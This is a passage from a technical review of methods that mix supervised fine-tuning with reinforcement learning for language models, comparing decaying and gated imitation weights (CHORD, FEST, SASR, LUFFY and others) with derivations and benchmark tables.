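Whether the two gradients conflict depends more on the source of the training text than on whether the loss is called imitation or RL. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that SFT on the model's own correct answers updates the model in the same direction as REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm, with a reward of 1 or 0. The two gradients can therefore conflict only when the demonstrations differ from what the model would write itself.

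Yuan and colleagues measured the conflict between SFT and GRPO gradients over 100 steps of joint training. Their "conflict ratio" averaged 0.505 and stayed between 0.499 and 0.513, which they interpret as persistent conflict. They don't define the ratio precisely, but it could be the share of parameters where the two gradients have opposite signs, or the share of updates where their cosine is negative. Unrelated gradients would also give about 0.5 under either definition.

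If the ratio counts parameters and the gradient entries are roughly normally distributed, a ratio of 0.505 corresponds to a cosine of about −0.016. The limit on $\mu$ would then be 0.86 if the SFT gradient were ten times as long as the RL gradient, and 0.39 if it were a hundred times as long. A conflict this weak would matter only if the two gradients differed greatly in size.

Yu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to shop on a simulated website and found a negative cosine between the two gradients in 48.2% of updates, which is close to what chance would produce. Their second signal came from the same model rather than from expert text. With extra instructions, the model scored the actions it had chosen itself.

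*GRRR* (2026) reports that in models trained in two stages, RL's changes to the weights were nearly perpendicular to SFT's, or weakly opposed. It also notes that even random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions. When SFT and RL were applied independently, their changes were more closely aligned, so the relationship may depend on what the model has already learned.

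A different approach is to remove the conflict and see whether training improves. CORD, the method of Yu and colleagues, checks the sign of the dot product at each update. If it is negative, CORD removes the part of the second gradient that opposes RL:

$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g_{\text{RL}}\cdot g}{|g_{\text{RL}}|^2}\,g_{\text{RL}}$$

In the two-parameter example, $(-3, 4)$ becomes $(0, 4)$, and reward rises to first order at any $\mu$ below 1. Yu and colleagues added this step to three training methods on two tasks. Success rose by 1.5 to 15.9 percentage points in five of the six comparisons and fell by 0.3 points in the other. These results suggest that opposing components can do harm even when they are no more common than chance, but each comes from one training seed.

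Two other methods apply similar corrections to SFT. *CGL* (2026), which trains models to operate graphical interfaces, removes the part of the SFT gradient that opposes the RL gradient. *GTA* (2025), a method for text classification, drops the SFT loss from any update in which the two gradients conflict. Running HPT-G with either correction would directly test the conflict hypothesis.

No published study appears to have measured the angle between SFT and RL gradients at the moment of a collapse. For HPT-G, testing whether they conflict would only require saving the two parts of each update separately and computing the dot product of the RL gradient on $D_I$ with the total. If conflict caused the collapse, that product should become negative before accuracy on $D_I$ starts to fall, and its magnitude should exceed its variation between random halves of the same batch.

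## Lowering the supervised weight over time

The RL gradient shrinks as a model learns to solve its training problems, so a supervised weight $\mu$ that is safe early in training can become too large later. The simplest remedy is to lower $\mu$ during training. The model then imitates the expert while it still fails many problems, and imitation fades before it can do much damage.

That damage could take two forms. Yan and colleagues stress memorisation, and if that is the main problem, decay should matter most for a tiny set such as $D_E$. Imitation could also keep pulling the model away from whatever currently earns reward, in which case decay should help even if the model sees each demonstration only once or twice.

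### A decaying term in robot learning

The idea is older than its use in language models. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, trained a simulated robot hand with 24 joints to move a ball, turn a pen, open a door and hammer in a nail. They had 25 demonstrations of each task. Their method, DAPG, first trains the policy by imitation alone, then switches to RL with an extra imitation term in the gradient:

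$$g = \sum_{(s,a)\in\rho_\pi} A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s) \;+\; \sum_{(s,a)\in\rho_D} w_k\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s), \qquad w_k = \lambda_0\lambda_1^k \max_{\rho_\pi} A$$

Here $s$ is the state of the hand and the object, and $a$ is the action. The first sum runs over the policy's own attempts $\rho_\pi$ and the second over the demonstrations $\rho_D$. With $\lambda_0 = 0.1$ and $\lambda_1 = 0.95$, the factor $\lambda_1^k$ shrinks by 5% at each iteration $k$ and halves about every 14 iterations. The last factor is the largest advantage among the policy's current attempts, so the imitation term also shrinks whenever the reward signal does, whereas a constant $\mu$ would not adjust.

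Rajeswaran and colleagues reason that the expert's actions are at least as good as the policy's at first, but that once the policy performs about as well as the expert, imitation would only bias the gradient. They don't mention memorisation or collapse.

DAPG reached a 90% success rate in 30 to 55 iterations, while RL alone needed 146 to 880 even with a hand-designed reward. When DAPG reached that rate, $\lambda_1^k$ had fallen to between 6% and 21% of its initial value. The results were not very sensitive to the choice of $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$. The paper includes no run with a constant imitation weight, so its results don't show how much the decay contributed.

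### CHORD-μ and fixed weights

CHORD-μ, one of two versions of the method by Zhang and colleagues, trains language models with a decaying weight $\mu$ on the SFT loss. In the mathematics experiments, $\mu$ falls from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps and then stays there. The SFT loss therefore starts with nine times the weight of the RL loss and ends with one nineteenth of it.

Zhang and colleagues compared this schedule with fixed weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, all of which gave lower training reward. The two larger weights did the most harm, while 0.02 did not significantly improve on RL alone. They suggest that a fixed weight makes the model fit two different ways of reasoning throughout training, so it never settles on either.

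The total amount of imitation doesn't explain the difference. If $\mu$ falls in a straight line and the run lasts the maximum of 1,500 steps, $\mu$ averages about 0.11. A fixed weight of 0.1 supplies nearly as much imitation overall, but spreads it evenly instead of concentrating it at the start.

Memorisation isn't a good explanation either. When $\mu$ reached its minimum after 200 steps, the model had gone through its demonstrations only about 2.6 times. On $D_E$, 200 steps would be 200 passes. A schedule meant to prevent memorisation would have to be based on the number of passes rather than steps.

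On the mathematics tests, CHORD-μ also beat the strongest two-stage recipe, in which RL starts from the best SFT model.

| Test | RL alone | Best SFT, then RL | CHORD-μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 52.1 | 58.4 | 60.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.2 | 17.1 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.5 | 16.3 | 17.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 45.8 | 51.3 | 43.3 |
| BFCL (tool use) | 77.1 | 76.1 | 77.6 |

The margins over the two-stage recipe are small. On 30 AIME questions, 1.6 points is about half a question. CHORD-μ gained in mathematics but did worse than both alternatives on the general questions in MMLU-Pro.

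Lowering $\mu$ over time didn't prevent the distribution shift. Reward still dipped early in training before recovering, and the final model's mathematics answers averaged 6,081 tokens, close to R1's 6,132 and far above the 1,423 averaged after RL alone. The model picked up R1's long style while $\mu$ was high and largely kept it after $\mu$ fell.

Someone also has to choose how long the schedule runs. Zhang and colleagues used 200 steps for mathematics, 30 for tool use and 50 for medical questions. *GAC* (2026), which builds on CHORD, calls scheduled mixtures heuristic and replaces the schedule with an automatic controller. Other methods set the weight from the model's current reward.

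### Four settings for a data-analysis agent

Imitation did more to stabilise training in *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents*. The task was to analyse data files by writing and running code over several rounds. The paper compares four supervised weights on a 7-billion-parameter model, without a separate SFT stage beforehand.

| Supervised weight | Reward for correct answers during training |
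|---|---|
| 0 (RL alone) | Declines almost continuously |
| 0.2 | Rises with large swings, then collapses |
| Fixed at a high level | Rises briefly, then declines gradually as entropy falls |
| Cosine decay from 0.9 to 0.05 | Remains stable |

RL alone was a strong baseline in Yan and colleagues' experiments, but it failed here. According to the paper, this was because the model was too weak at multi-step reasoning to produce many good attempts, and because the mixture of file types and programming languages made the training data uneven. Under these conditions, a supervised weight of 0.2 was too low to keep the policy stable.

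The cosine curve, however, falls below 0.2, the weight that led to collapse, about 72% of the way through the decay. If the decay spans the whole run, the stable run spent more than a quarter of its training below that weight. So a low weight was safe late in that run, and may have been too low only for a model that hadn't yet had enough strong imitation.

The constant pull towards the expert's style explains the decline at the high fixed weight better than overfitting does. The paper attributes the decline to overfitting, which it says traps the policy in the expert's rigid patterns of thought. But under the paper's standard settings, joint training makes only one pass through the data, and the model can hardly have memorised solutions it imitated once.

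These are single training curves, and the paper doesn't give the value of the high weight. The schedule was also not the only control on imitation, because the method applied only the SFT loss to a prompt when all the attempts at it earned the same reward. Some imitation therefore continued on the hardest and easiest prompts.

For the final agent, the developers added an initial SFT stage and then used the decaying mixture. The agent averaged 68.1% across three benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for SFT followed by RL. The two-stage runs collapsed so easily that the developers ran many trials and picked a good checkpoint.

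Other methods differ in what they reduce and when. *PACT* (2026) keeps an overall supervised coefficient of 0.1 but gradually supervises less of the expert's reasoning and separately reduces the weight on tool calls. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the combination scored 33.2 on a tool-use benchmark, compared with 31.2 for supervising only the reasoning and 27.7 for supervising only the tool calls. *CriPO* (2026) uses a self-distillation loss, in which the model learns from its own better-informed predictions, and lowers the loss's base weight only during the last quarter of training. CHORD-μ finishes its decay much earlier, after 13% of a 1,500-step run.

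### The preference loss in FEST

FEST, the method of Yan and colleagues, lowers the weight on each demonstration as the model learns to favour that demonstration over its own answers, rather than on a schedule.

FEST applies GRPO to the answer-only set $D_I$ and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to the 128 demonstrations in $D_E$. DPO trains a model to prefer one answer to another. In FEST, the preferred answer $y^+$ is always the demonstration, and the rejected answer $y^-$ is a new rollout from the current model. Yan and colleagues measure how far each answer's log-probability has moved since the start of training:

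$$r^+ = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}, \qquad r^- = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. The gap $\Delta = r^+ - r^-$ is positive if training has favoured the demonstration over the rollout. With $z = \beta\Delta$, where $\beta$ is a small positive constant, the loss for one pair and the total loss are

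$$L_E = -\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad L = L_I + c\,L_E$$

Here $L_I$ is the GRPO loss on $D_I$, and $c$ sets the balance between the two data sets. Differentiating $L_E$ gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_E = -\frac{\beta}{1+e^z}\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big]$$

Training moves against this gradient, so it makes the demonstration more probable and the rollout less probable. The same weight, $w = \beta/(1+e^z)$, scales both changes. Yan and colleagues identify in this gradient the three components that training on so few demonstrations needs: supervised learning, on-policy learning and a decaying weight.

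At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so $\Delta = 0$ and $w = \beta/2$. The weight then depends on the gap as follows:

| Gap $\Delta$ | $z$ at $\beta = 0.01$ | $w$ at $\beta = 0.1$ | $w$ at $\beta = 0.01$ | $w$ at $\beta = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 256 | 2.56 | below $10^{-12}$ | 0.00072 | 0.00044 |
| 1,000 | 10 | practically 0 | 0.00000045 | 0.00027 |

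The weight falls to about a seventh of its starting value at $z = 2.56$ and to about 1/11,000 of it at $z = 10$. With $\beta = 0.01$, $z = 10$ corresponds to a gap of 1,000 between the log-probabilities of the demonstration and the rollout. A gap this size doesn't require a large change in the model, because log-probabilities add up over every token. Raising the probability of each token in a 6,000-token demonstration by 18% adds about 1,000 to the gap if the rollout's probability stays the same.

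With a smaller $\beta$, the weight $w$ starts lower but lasts longer. Using the approximation $w \approx \beta e^{-z}$, Yan and colleagues calculate that dividing $\beta$ by ten leaves $w$ unchanged at $z \approx 2.56$. The exact formula puts this balance point at about 3.1. Above it, a smaller $\beta$ provides more imitation.

In their measurements, $z$ averages 2.56 when $\beta$ is slightly above 0.001, which implies a typical gap somewhat below 2,560. At $\beta = 0.01$, a typical pair would have a $z$ of around 20 and almost no weight, so only the few demonstrations that the model fits worst would still affect training. Yan and colleagues compare a large $\beta$ to a switch and a small one to a constant signal.

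The imitation weight $w$ depends on $z$ rather than on time, so it can rise again. If RL makes a demonstration less likely relative to the model's own answers, $z$ falls and $w$ rises, though never above $\beta$. A fixed schedule would keep lowering the weight even then.

FEST also uses different values of $\beta$ for different rollouts:

| Result of the rollout | $\beta$ in FEST-DPO | $\beta$ in FEST-GRPO |
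|---|---|---|
| Wrong, like every other rollout for the prompt | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Wrong, but another rollout is correct | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Correct | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The last row means that FEST lowers the probability of even the model's correct answers to the demonstration problems. Yan and colleagues accept this because they want to draw the model towards the expert's solutions rather than make it reject its own answers completely. Including the correct answers seems to hurt performance. With $\beta = 0.1$ for all wrong rollouts, FEST-DPO scored 40.22 when $\beta$ was also 0.1 for correct rollouts and 41.76 when it was zero, which removes those pairs from the loss.

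Strong decay doesn't seem necessary for stability. One run used $\beta = 0.001$ for every rollout, which keeps the supervised weight at a typical gap to at least a seventh of its starting value. It scored 40.24, slightly above the 39.79 of RL alone.

### FEST-GRPO

FEST-DPO sets $c = 0.01$ to offset the large gradients of its preference loss. FEST-GRPO avoids the need for this by splitting the preference gradient into two parts:

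1. The part that raises the probability of the demonstration is an ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by $w$.
2. The part that lowers the probability of the rollout is equivalent to REINFORCE with a reward of $-w$. FEST-GRPO replaces it with a GRPO loss in which the advantage is negative.

GRPO's clip now limits how far an update can lower the probability of each token in the rollout. Both parts apply per token, like the GRPO loss on $D_I$, and $c$ can be 1.

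In both versions of FEST, a correct answer to a demonstration problem gets no positive reward. On-policy learning on $D_E$ only lowers the probability of text the model has just written. HPT-G and ReLIFT-G, by contrast, reinforce the model's correct answers to those problems.

### Results and ablation

With 128 demonstrations, FEST-DPO scored 41.98 on Avg@8 and FEST-GRPO scored 42.36, compared with 39.79 for RL alone. Both also solved more questions at least once in eight attempts, with Pass@8 rising from 59.67 for RL alone to 60.08 for FEST-DPO and 61.06 for FEST-GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, FEST-DPO scored 38.68 and FEST-GRPO 36.32, while RL alone scored 34.81.

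The choice of demonstrations made little difference. On the three random sets and the curated one, both versions scored between 41.18 and 42.38. Yan and colleagues trained FEST about 19 times, including runs with other set sizes and values of $\beta$, and report no collapse. FEST is therefore fairly reliable on this model and task, but these runs don't show which part of it prevents collapse.

An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, is more informative. The paper's tables list the full method's score as either 42.36 or 42.38.

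| Training added to RL on $D_I$ | Avg@8 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.79 |
| Ordinary RL on $D_E$ (RL-G) | 40.55 |
| Imitation of $D_E$ with FEST's decaying weight | 39.91 |
| On-policy learning on $D_E$ with the decaying weight, no imitation | 28.83 |
| Imitation with a fixed weight, on the full data set | 37.26 |
| Imitation and on-policy learning on $D_E$ with the decaying weight (FEST-GRPO) | 42.36 |

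With 128 demonstrations, imitation with a decaying weight scored only 0.12 points above RL alone. The gain of about 2.5 points appeared only when the model also learned to move away from its own rollouts.

With that on-policy part but no imitation, the model scored 28.83, lower even than HPT-G's 32.02. Yan and colleagues explain that late in training the model received only negative signals on $D_E$, with no examples of what to write instead, and eventually collapsed. They don't show how suddenly this happened. The run had a decaying weight and no imitation, so decay doesn't guarantee stability, and training on $D_E$ can lead to collapse even without expert text.

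The fixed-weight run isn't a fair test of decay because it used the full data set of about 46,000 demonstrations. Training went through that set fewer than two times, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the run's score of 37.26. As with CHORD-μ and the data-analysis agent, a constant weight was harmful even when the demonstrations hardly repeated.

### Decay and the collapse of HPT-G and ReLIFT-G

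Yan and colleagues did not test decay as the only change to HPT-G or ReLIFT-G. They also did not test FEST on the 128 demonstrations with a constant weight instead of a decaying one.

FEST differs from HPT-G in at least two other ways that could explain its stability. It doesn't reward correct answers on $D_E$, which removes the RL that supposedly overfitted the policy there. It also imitates very weakly from the start. When all eight rollouts for a prompt fail, HPT-G applies the SFT loss with a weight of 1, while FEST-GRPO starts at $0.005/2 = 0.0025$. If both average the loss over tokens the same way, FEST-GRPO's imitation is 400 times weaker before any decay.

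Adding a schedule to HPT-G would be simple. As the weight $\mu$ on its SFT loss approached zero, HPT-G would become RL-G, which trained fairly steadily. If $\mu$ were close to zero by the middle of the run and accuracy still collapsed, imitation at that point could not be the trigger. If training stayed stable, mid-training imitation would probably be part of the cause, but the reason for the damage would remain unclear, because lowering $\mu$ weakens the distribution shift, the repeated fitting of the demonstrations and the conflict between gradients all at once.

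A second run with a small constant weight would show whether HPT-G needs decay or just less imitation. All the schedules should have the same average weight, so that they differ only in timing. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses such a design for the share of supervised data in RL training. One schedule holds the share at 0.5%, one lowers it from 1% to zero, one raises it from zero to 1%, and one lowers it from 2% to zero by the halfway point.

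For HPT-G, the rising schedule would be the most informative because it would apply most of the imitation after RL had already fitted the policy closely to $D_E$. Yan and colleagues think imitation is most dangerous at that point. If they are right, that run should collapse more severely than one with a constant weight and the same total amount of imitation.

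## Applying the supervised term selectively

A decaying schedule weakens imitation on every demonstration, including those for problems the model still can't solve. Gating instead applies the SFT loss only where some measurement suggests imitation will help. Existing gates depend on the model's success rate, the norm of the SFT gradient, the probability of each token, or the importance of each parameter to RL. Gates control how often imitation happens, and some also limit how much each imitation step changes the model.

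### The Q-filter

Like decay, gating began in robot learning. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017), Nair, McGrew and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm with 100 human demonstrations per task. On the task of sliding a puck to a target, only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded, so imitating all of them would have taught the robot many mistakes.

Their method trains two networks. The actor chooses an action $\pi(s)$ in each state $s$, and the critic estimates $Q(s,a)$, the future reward that follows from taking action $a$ there. The Q-filter applies the imitation loss only where the critic rates the demonstrated action $a_i$ above the actor's own choice:

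$$L = \sum_i \|\pi(s_i) - a_i\|^2\;\mathbf{1}\big[Q(s_i,a_i) > Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big]$$

The last factor is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. As the actor improves, fewer demonstrated actions meet the condition, so the influence of imitation decreases without a preset schedule.

With this method, the arm stacked three blocks 99% of the time, compared with 1% for imitation alone and 0% for RL without demonstrations. The arm learned more slowly when Nair and colleagues removed the filter. On taller stacks, the filter gave mixed results.

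Later work in robotics found problems with the abrupt switch. According to *SCAPE* (2021), the switch tends to make the gradients oscillate, which can keep the policy from converging. *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023) reports worse results with a Q-filter than with an imitation weight that falls smoothly. It suggests that the lack of a smooth transition and the critic's errors early in training may explain the difference.

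GRPO has no critic, but the answer checker provides a rough substitute. A correct demonstration earns a reward of 1, and the model's expected reward on the same prompt is its success rate. Applied literally, the Q-filter would therefore imitate the demonstration whenever at least one attempt fails. HPT's rule for Qwen models is much stricter and imitates only when all eight attempts fail. This rule avoids the critic's errors but still switches abruptly.

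### Gates that depend on reward

According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, HPT's default threshold for Llama models is two correct answers out of eight, so these models imitate more often than Qwen models at the same success rate.

In Yan and colleagues' full-data run of HPT, imitation fell to about 2% while test accuracy kept rising, and they cite this as support for letting imitation decay. But HPT imitates less because the model is solving more problems, so the run doesn't show that reducing imitation caused the improvement.

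The 2% may also understate how many prompts still triggered imitation. A prompt that gets the SFT loss contributes one demonstration, while a prompt that gets the RL loss contributes eight rollouts. If the figure counts answers in this way and $s$ is the share of prompts with the SFT loss, then

$$\frac{s}{s + 8(1-s)} = 0.02$$

which gives $s \approx 0.14$. That would be about 18 prompts in a batch of 128.

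A gate can also change the supervised weight gradually. Zhang and colleagues tried setting it from the average reward $\bar r$ of the current rollouts:

$$\mu = \max(0,\ \tau - \bar r)$$

Imitation stops when the average reward reaches a threshold $\tau$. This rule was tested on tool use, where a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0.

| Average reward | $\mu$ at $\tau = 0.5$ | $\mu$ at $\tau = 0.7$ |
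|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The model scored 78.1 on the BFCL benchmark with $\tau = 0.5$ and 75.6 with $\tau = 0.7$, compared with 77.1 for RL alone and 77.6 for the fixed decay schedule. Zhang and colleagues think the higher threshold imposed too much imitation on a model that was already doing fairly well. The rule replaces the choice of a schedule length with the choice of $\tau$, and relative to either baseline, $\tau = 0.7$ lowered the score by more than $\tau = 0.5$ raised it.

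The weight under this rule can't exceed $\tau$, whereas HPT sets the weight to 1 for a failed prompt. But both rules give imitation more weight when reward collapses. If average reward fell from 0.6 to 0.1, the rule with $\tau = 0.5$ would raise $\mu$ from 0 to 0.4. This increase would help if the model needed guidance, but do harm if imitation had caused the fall.

### SASR and the SFT gradient

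SASR, the method that Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Step-wise Adaptive Integration of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, doesn't use reward to decide when to imitate. It begins with a warm-up of SFT alone and records the length $G_0$ of the SFT gradient at the end. Each later step is either SFT or GRPO, and the probability of SFT is

$$P_{\text{SFT}} = \frac{G}{G + \gamma G_0}$$

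where $G$ is the length of the gradient at the most recent SFT step and $\gamma$ is a constant. With $\gamma = 1$, the probability is 50% if $G$ equals $G_0$, 75% if it is three times as long and 9% if it is a tenth as long.

The rule treats a large gradient as a sign that the model has moved away from the demonstrations, because the SFT loss has the same gradient as the KL divergence between the demonstrations and the model. But the gradient measures how steeply that divergence changes, so it can be small even when the model is far from the demonstrations.

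On a small set like $D_E$, this rule would nearly stop imitation once the model had memorised the solutions, because the SFT gradient would be close to zero. If RL later moved the model away from those solutions, imitation would become more frequent and stronger. For example, if $G$ rose from $G_0$ to $3G_0$, SFT steps would be 1.5 times as likely and each SFT gradient three times as long, so the average imitation gradient per step would be 4.5 times as large, unless SASR's cap on gradient length reduced it.

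SASR also updates $G$ only when it takes an SFT step. If the probability of an SFT step is 9%, these steps are about 11 steps apart on average, so the gate can react late.

Chen, Liu and colleagues tested SASR on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and logic puzzles about knights and knaves. They used a different model for each task, each with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

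| Training | GSM8K | MATH | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 14.6 | 3 |
| SFT alone | 75.2 | 21.2 | 28 |
| GRPO alone | 55.7 | 17.0 | 9 |
| Two passes of SFT, then one of GRPO | 81.4 | 16.0 | 33 |
| SFT and GRPO on alternate steps | 77.9 | 19.6 | 38 |
| Random choice, with SFT less likely over time | 79.5 | 20.4 | 39 |
| SASR | 80.3 | 23.0 | 42 |

SASR beat the decaying schedule by one to three points. GRPO alone was a weak baseline here because it left the GSM8K model worse than before training.

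The run that alternated the two losses applied both signals to the same few thousand problems and still improved on the untrained model in all three tasks. Ma and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model collapsed under a similar alternation. A smaller distribution shift may partly explain the difference, at least on MATH, where the demonstrations came from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a close relative of the model being trained.

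### Weighting each token

Reward gates and SASR treat a demonstration as a unit, although it contains some tokens that the model finds obvious and others that it finds very unlikely. CHORD-φ, the second version of the method by Zhang and colleagues, multiplies the SFT loss on each expert token by

$$\phi(p) = p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to that token. The weight is 0.0099 at $p = 0.01$, 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 again at $p = 0.99$. Very unlikely tokens get little weight because learning them could disrupt the policy, and very likely tokens get little because reinforcing them would reduce entropy. Most of the learning comes from tokens about which the model is undecided.

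CHORD-φ keeps $\mu$ fixed at 0.1. In the main experiments, it did better than RL alone, LUFFY and SASR on every test. These experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics and a 3-billion-parameter model for tool use.

| Test | RL alone | SASR | LUFFY | CHORD-φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 52.1 | 54.0 | 52.8 | 62.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.2 | 12.7 | 16.6 | 18.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.5 | 11.1 | 14.3 | 17.2 |
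| MMLU-Pro | 45.8 | 45.1 | 44.0 | 56.2 |
| BFCL (tool use) | 77.1 | 74.7 | 76.1 | 78.5 |

On the mathematics tests, CHORD-φ scored about the same as CHORD-μ with its decaying schedule. They differed more on general questions, where CHORD-μ scored only 43.3 on MMLU-Pro. CHORD-φ also kept more of the model's own style, with mathematics answers averaging 2,444 tokens, compared with 6,081 for CHORD-μ. Its reward rose without the early dip.

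The token weight in CHORD-φ makes imitation weaker overall, but its success probably also depends on reducing the push on improbable tokens. Plain SFT at a fixed $\mu$ of 0.02 hardly improved on RL alone, even though the two methods push similarly on a token at $p = 0.5$. After multiplying by $\mu$, the push on that token's logit is 0.0125 under CHORD-φ and 0.01 under plain SFT. At $p = 0.01$, the push is 0.001 under CHORD-φ and 0.02 under plain SFT.

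Zhang and colleagues also tested a variant that weights each token by its probability but drops those above 0.4. It scored 75.9 on tool use, below RL alone, so $p(1-p)$ does more than remove tokens the model already predicts with high probability.

### LUFFY and SRFT

LUFFY places the demonstration in the rollout group, so the weight on expert text depends partly on reward. With eight rollouts and one demonstration, if $k$ of the rollouts are correct, the demonstration's advantage is

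$$1 - \frac{k+1}{9} = \frac{8-k}{9}$$

The weight on the SFT loss falls steadily as more rollouts succeed, from 0.89 when all fail to 0 when all succeed, whereas HPT's weight drops from 1 to 0 as soon as one rollout is correct.

LUFFY also reshapes the weight on each token, because ordinary importance weighting nearly ignores improbable ones. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* replaces $p$ in the objective with

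$$f(p) = \frac{p}{p+\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 0.1$$

Differentiating $f$ gives a weight of $\gamma p/(p+\gamma)^2$ on the gradient of $\log p$. This weight peaks at $p = 0.1$, while CHORD's peaks at $p = 0.5$. The table compares the gradient on one expert token before multiplying by LUFFY's advantage or CHORD's $\mu$.

| Probability of expert token | Plain SFT | CHORD-φ | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
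| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.081 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.069 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 |

On a token with $p = 0.01$, LUFFY pushes about eight times as hard as CHORD-φ and a twelfth as hard as plain SFT. CHORD-φ limits the push on any token to about 0.15, and LUFFY limits it to about 0.23. Zhang and colleagues argue that LUFFY's extra emphasis on improbable tokens can still disrupt an instruction-tuned model whose style is far from the expert's.

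*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* proves that training without the reshaping converges to a point where the gradient is zero. The proof assumes that the importance weights stay between fixed limits, and its error bound grows with the square root of the ratio between those limits. In practice, LUFFY doesn't clip the weights on expert text, so they can be very small, which can make the guarantee very loose. Accuracy could also fall temporarily even if training converges.

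SRFT, another mixed method, combines a demonstration in the rollout group with a separate SFT loss at every step. Improbable tokens have almost no influence on the gradient that Lv and colleagues derive for the demonstration in the group, as in ordinary importance weighting. The SFT loss restores that influence, with a strength that depends on the model's entropy.

SRFT's entropy weight applies to a whole demonstration, so within it the SFT loss still pushes a token at $p = 0.01$ about 99 times as hard as one at $p = 0.99$. Zhang and colleagues criticise SRFT for failing to separate useful tokens from irrelevant ones. In their tool-use test, SRFT scored 73.6, below RL alone, even though it had demonstrations for all 5,000 prompts, compared with only 500 for CHORD.

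### Protecting the parameters that RL needs

MIFO tries to protect what the model has learned from RL. Like ReLIFT, it collects failed prompts in a buffer, but it computes the SFT loss only on tokens where the model's prediction has high entropy. During SFT, it also freezes the parameters that matter most to RL.

Selecting tokens by entropy can give different results from weighting them by probability. Suppose the model gives the expert's token a probability of 0.05. If it gives the other 0.95 to a single token, entropy is low and MIFO doesn't apply the supervised term. If it spreads its probability evenly over 20 tokens, entropy is high and MIFO applies the term, with a gradient of magnitude 0.95 on the expert token's logit. CHORD's weight is the same in both cases because it depends on the probability of the expert's token, which hasn't changed.

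Zhang and colleagues tested a similar token rule without freezing any parameters. They trained on only the 5% of expert tokens with the highest entropy. This method scored 58.8 on AMC, compared with 55.0 for RL alone and 59.7 for CHORD-φ in the same setting. On AIME 2024 it scored 17.2, compared with 14.0 for CHORD-φ. Choosing tokens by entropy therefore seems a reasonable alternative.

Freezing parameters addresses gradient conflict more directly, because an SFT step can't reverse RL's changes to a frozen parameter. It doesn't fully protect the model's behaviour, though, because each output depends on all the parameters, and a large change to the others can still make the frozen ones less useful.

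MIFO's published results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B come from training with the full data set. On the four tests that Yan and colleagues also used, MIFO averages 38.3, while their own run of RL alone averages 37.7. They could not test MIFO on 128 demonstrations because they had no code or trained model for it.

### Results with 128 demonstrations

The token gates didn't beat plain RL when Yan and colleagues gave them only the 128 demonstrations in $D_E$.

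| Method | Avg@8 | Pass@8 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 39.79 | 59.67 | 77.78 | 43.25 | 34.81 |
| CHORD-φ | 37.56 | 55.19 | 76.03 | 42.47 | 35.82 |
| LUFFY | 37.90 | 55.88 | 74.88 | 43.49 | 31.72 |

Both methods lost about two points in average accuracy and four in Pass@8, although LUFFY was slightly ahead on OlympiadBench and CHORD-φ on MMLU-Pro. Each result comes from one training run.

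CHORD-φ and LUFFY improved quickly at first and then stagnated on the test questions, which Yan and colleagues interpret as a sign of overfitting. CHORD-φ's gate might not prevent this, because it reduces a token's weight as the model memorises the token, but the weight is still 0.09 when the token's probability $p$ reaches 0.9. With $\mu$ fixed at 0.1, training can keep fitting the same solutions for hundreds of steps, though more slowly.

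Unlike CHORD-φ, LUFFY applied both reward and expert text to $D_E$, yet it trained more steadily than HPT-G and ReLIFT-G. Yan and colleagues attribute this stability to its importance weights. The declining advantage it gives each demonstration may also have helped. LUFFY imitates a demonstration less as more of the eight rollouts on that prompt succeed, and stops once all eight do.

### Why a failure gate doesn't limit the update

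HPT and ReLIFT apply the supervised loss only when the model has failed, which limits how many demonstrations it imitates. When they do apply it, they use the ordinary SFT loss at full strength, no matter how far the model's own text is from the expert's.

Suppose the model fails all eight attempts at each of two problems. If it gives every expert token in the first solution a probability of 0.8, the supervised gradient on each token's logit has size 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If it gives every expert token in the second solution a probability of 0.2, the size is 0.8. HPT gives the supervised loss the same weight on both problems, although the gradient is four times as large on the second. Selecting problems by failure may even favor larger updates, because the model is likely to assign low probability to solutions of problems it can't solve.

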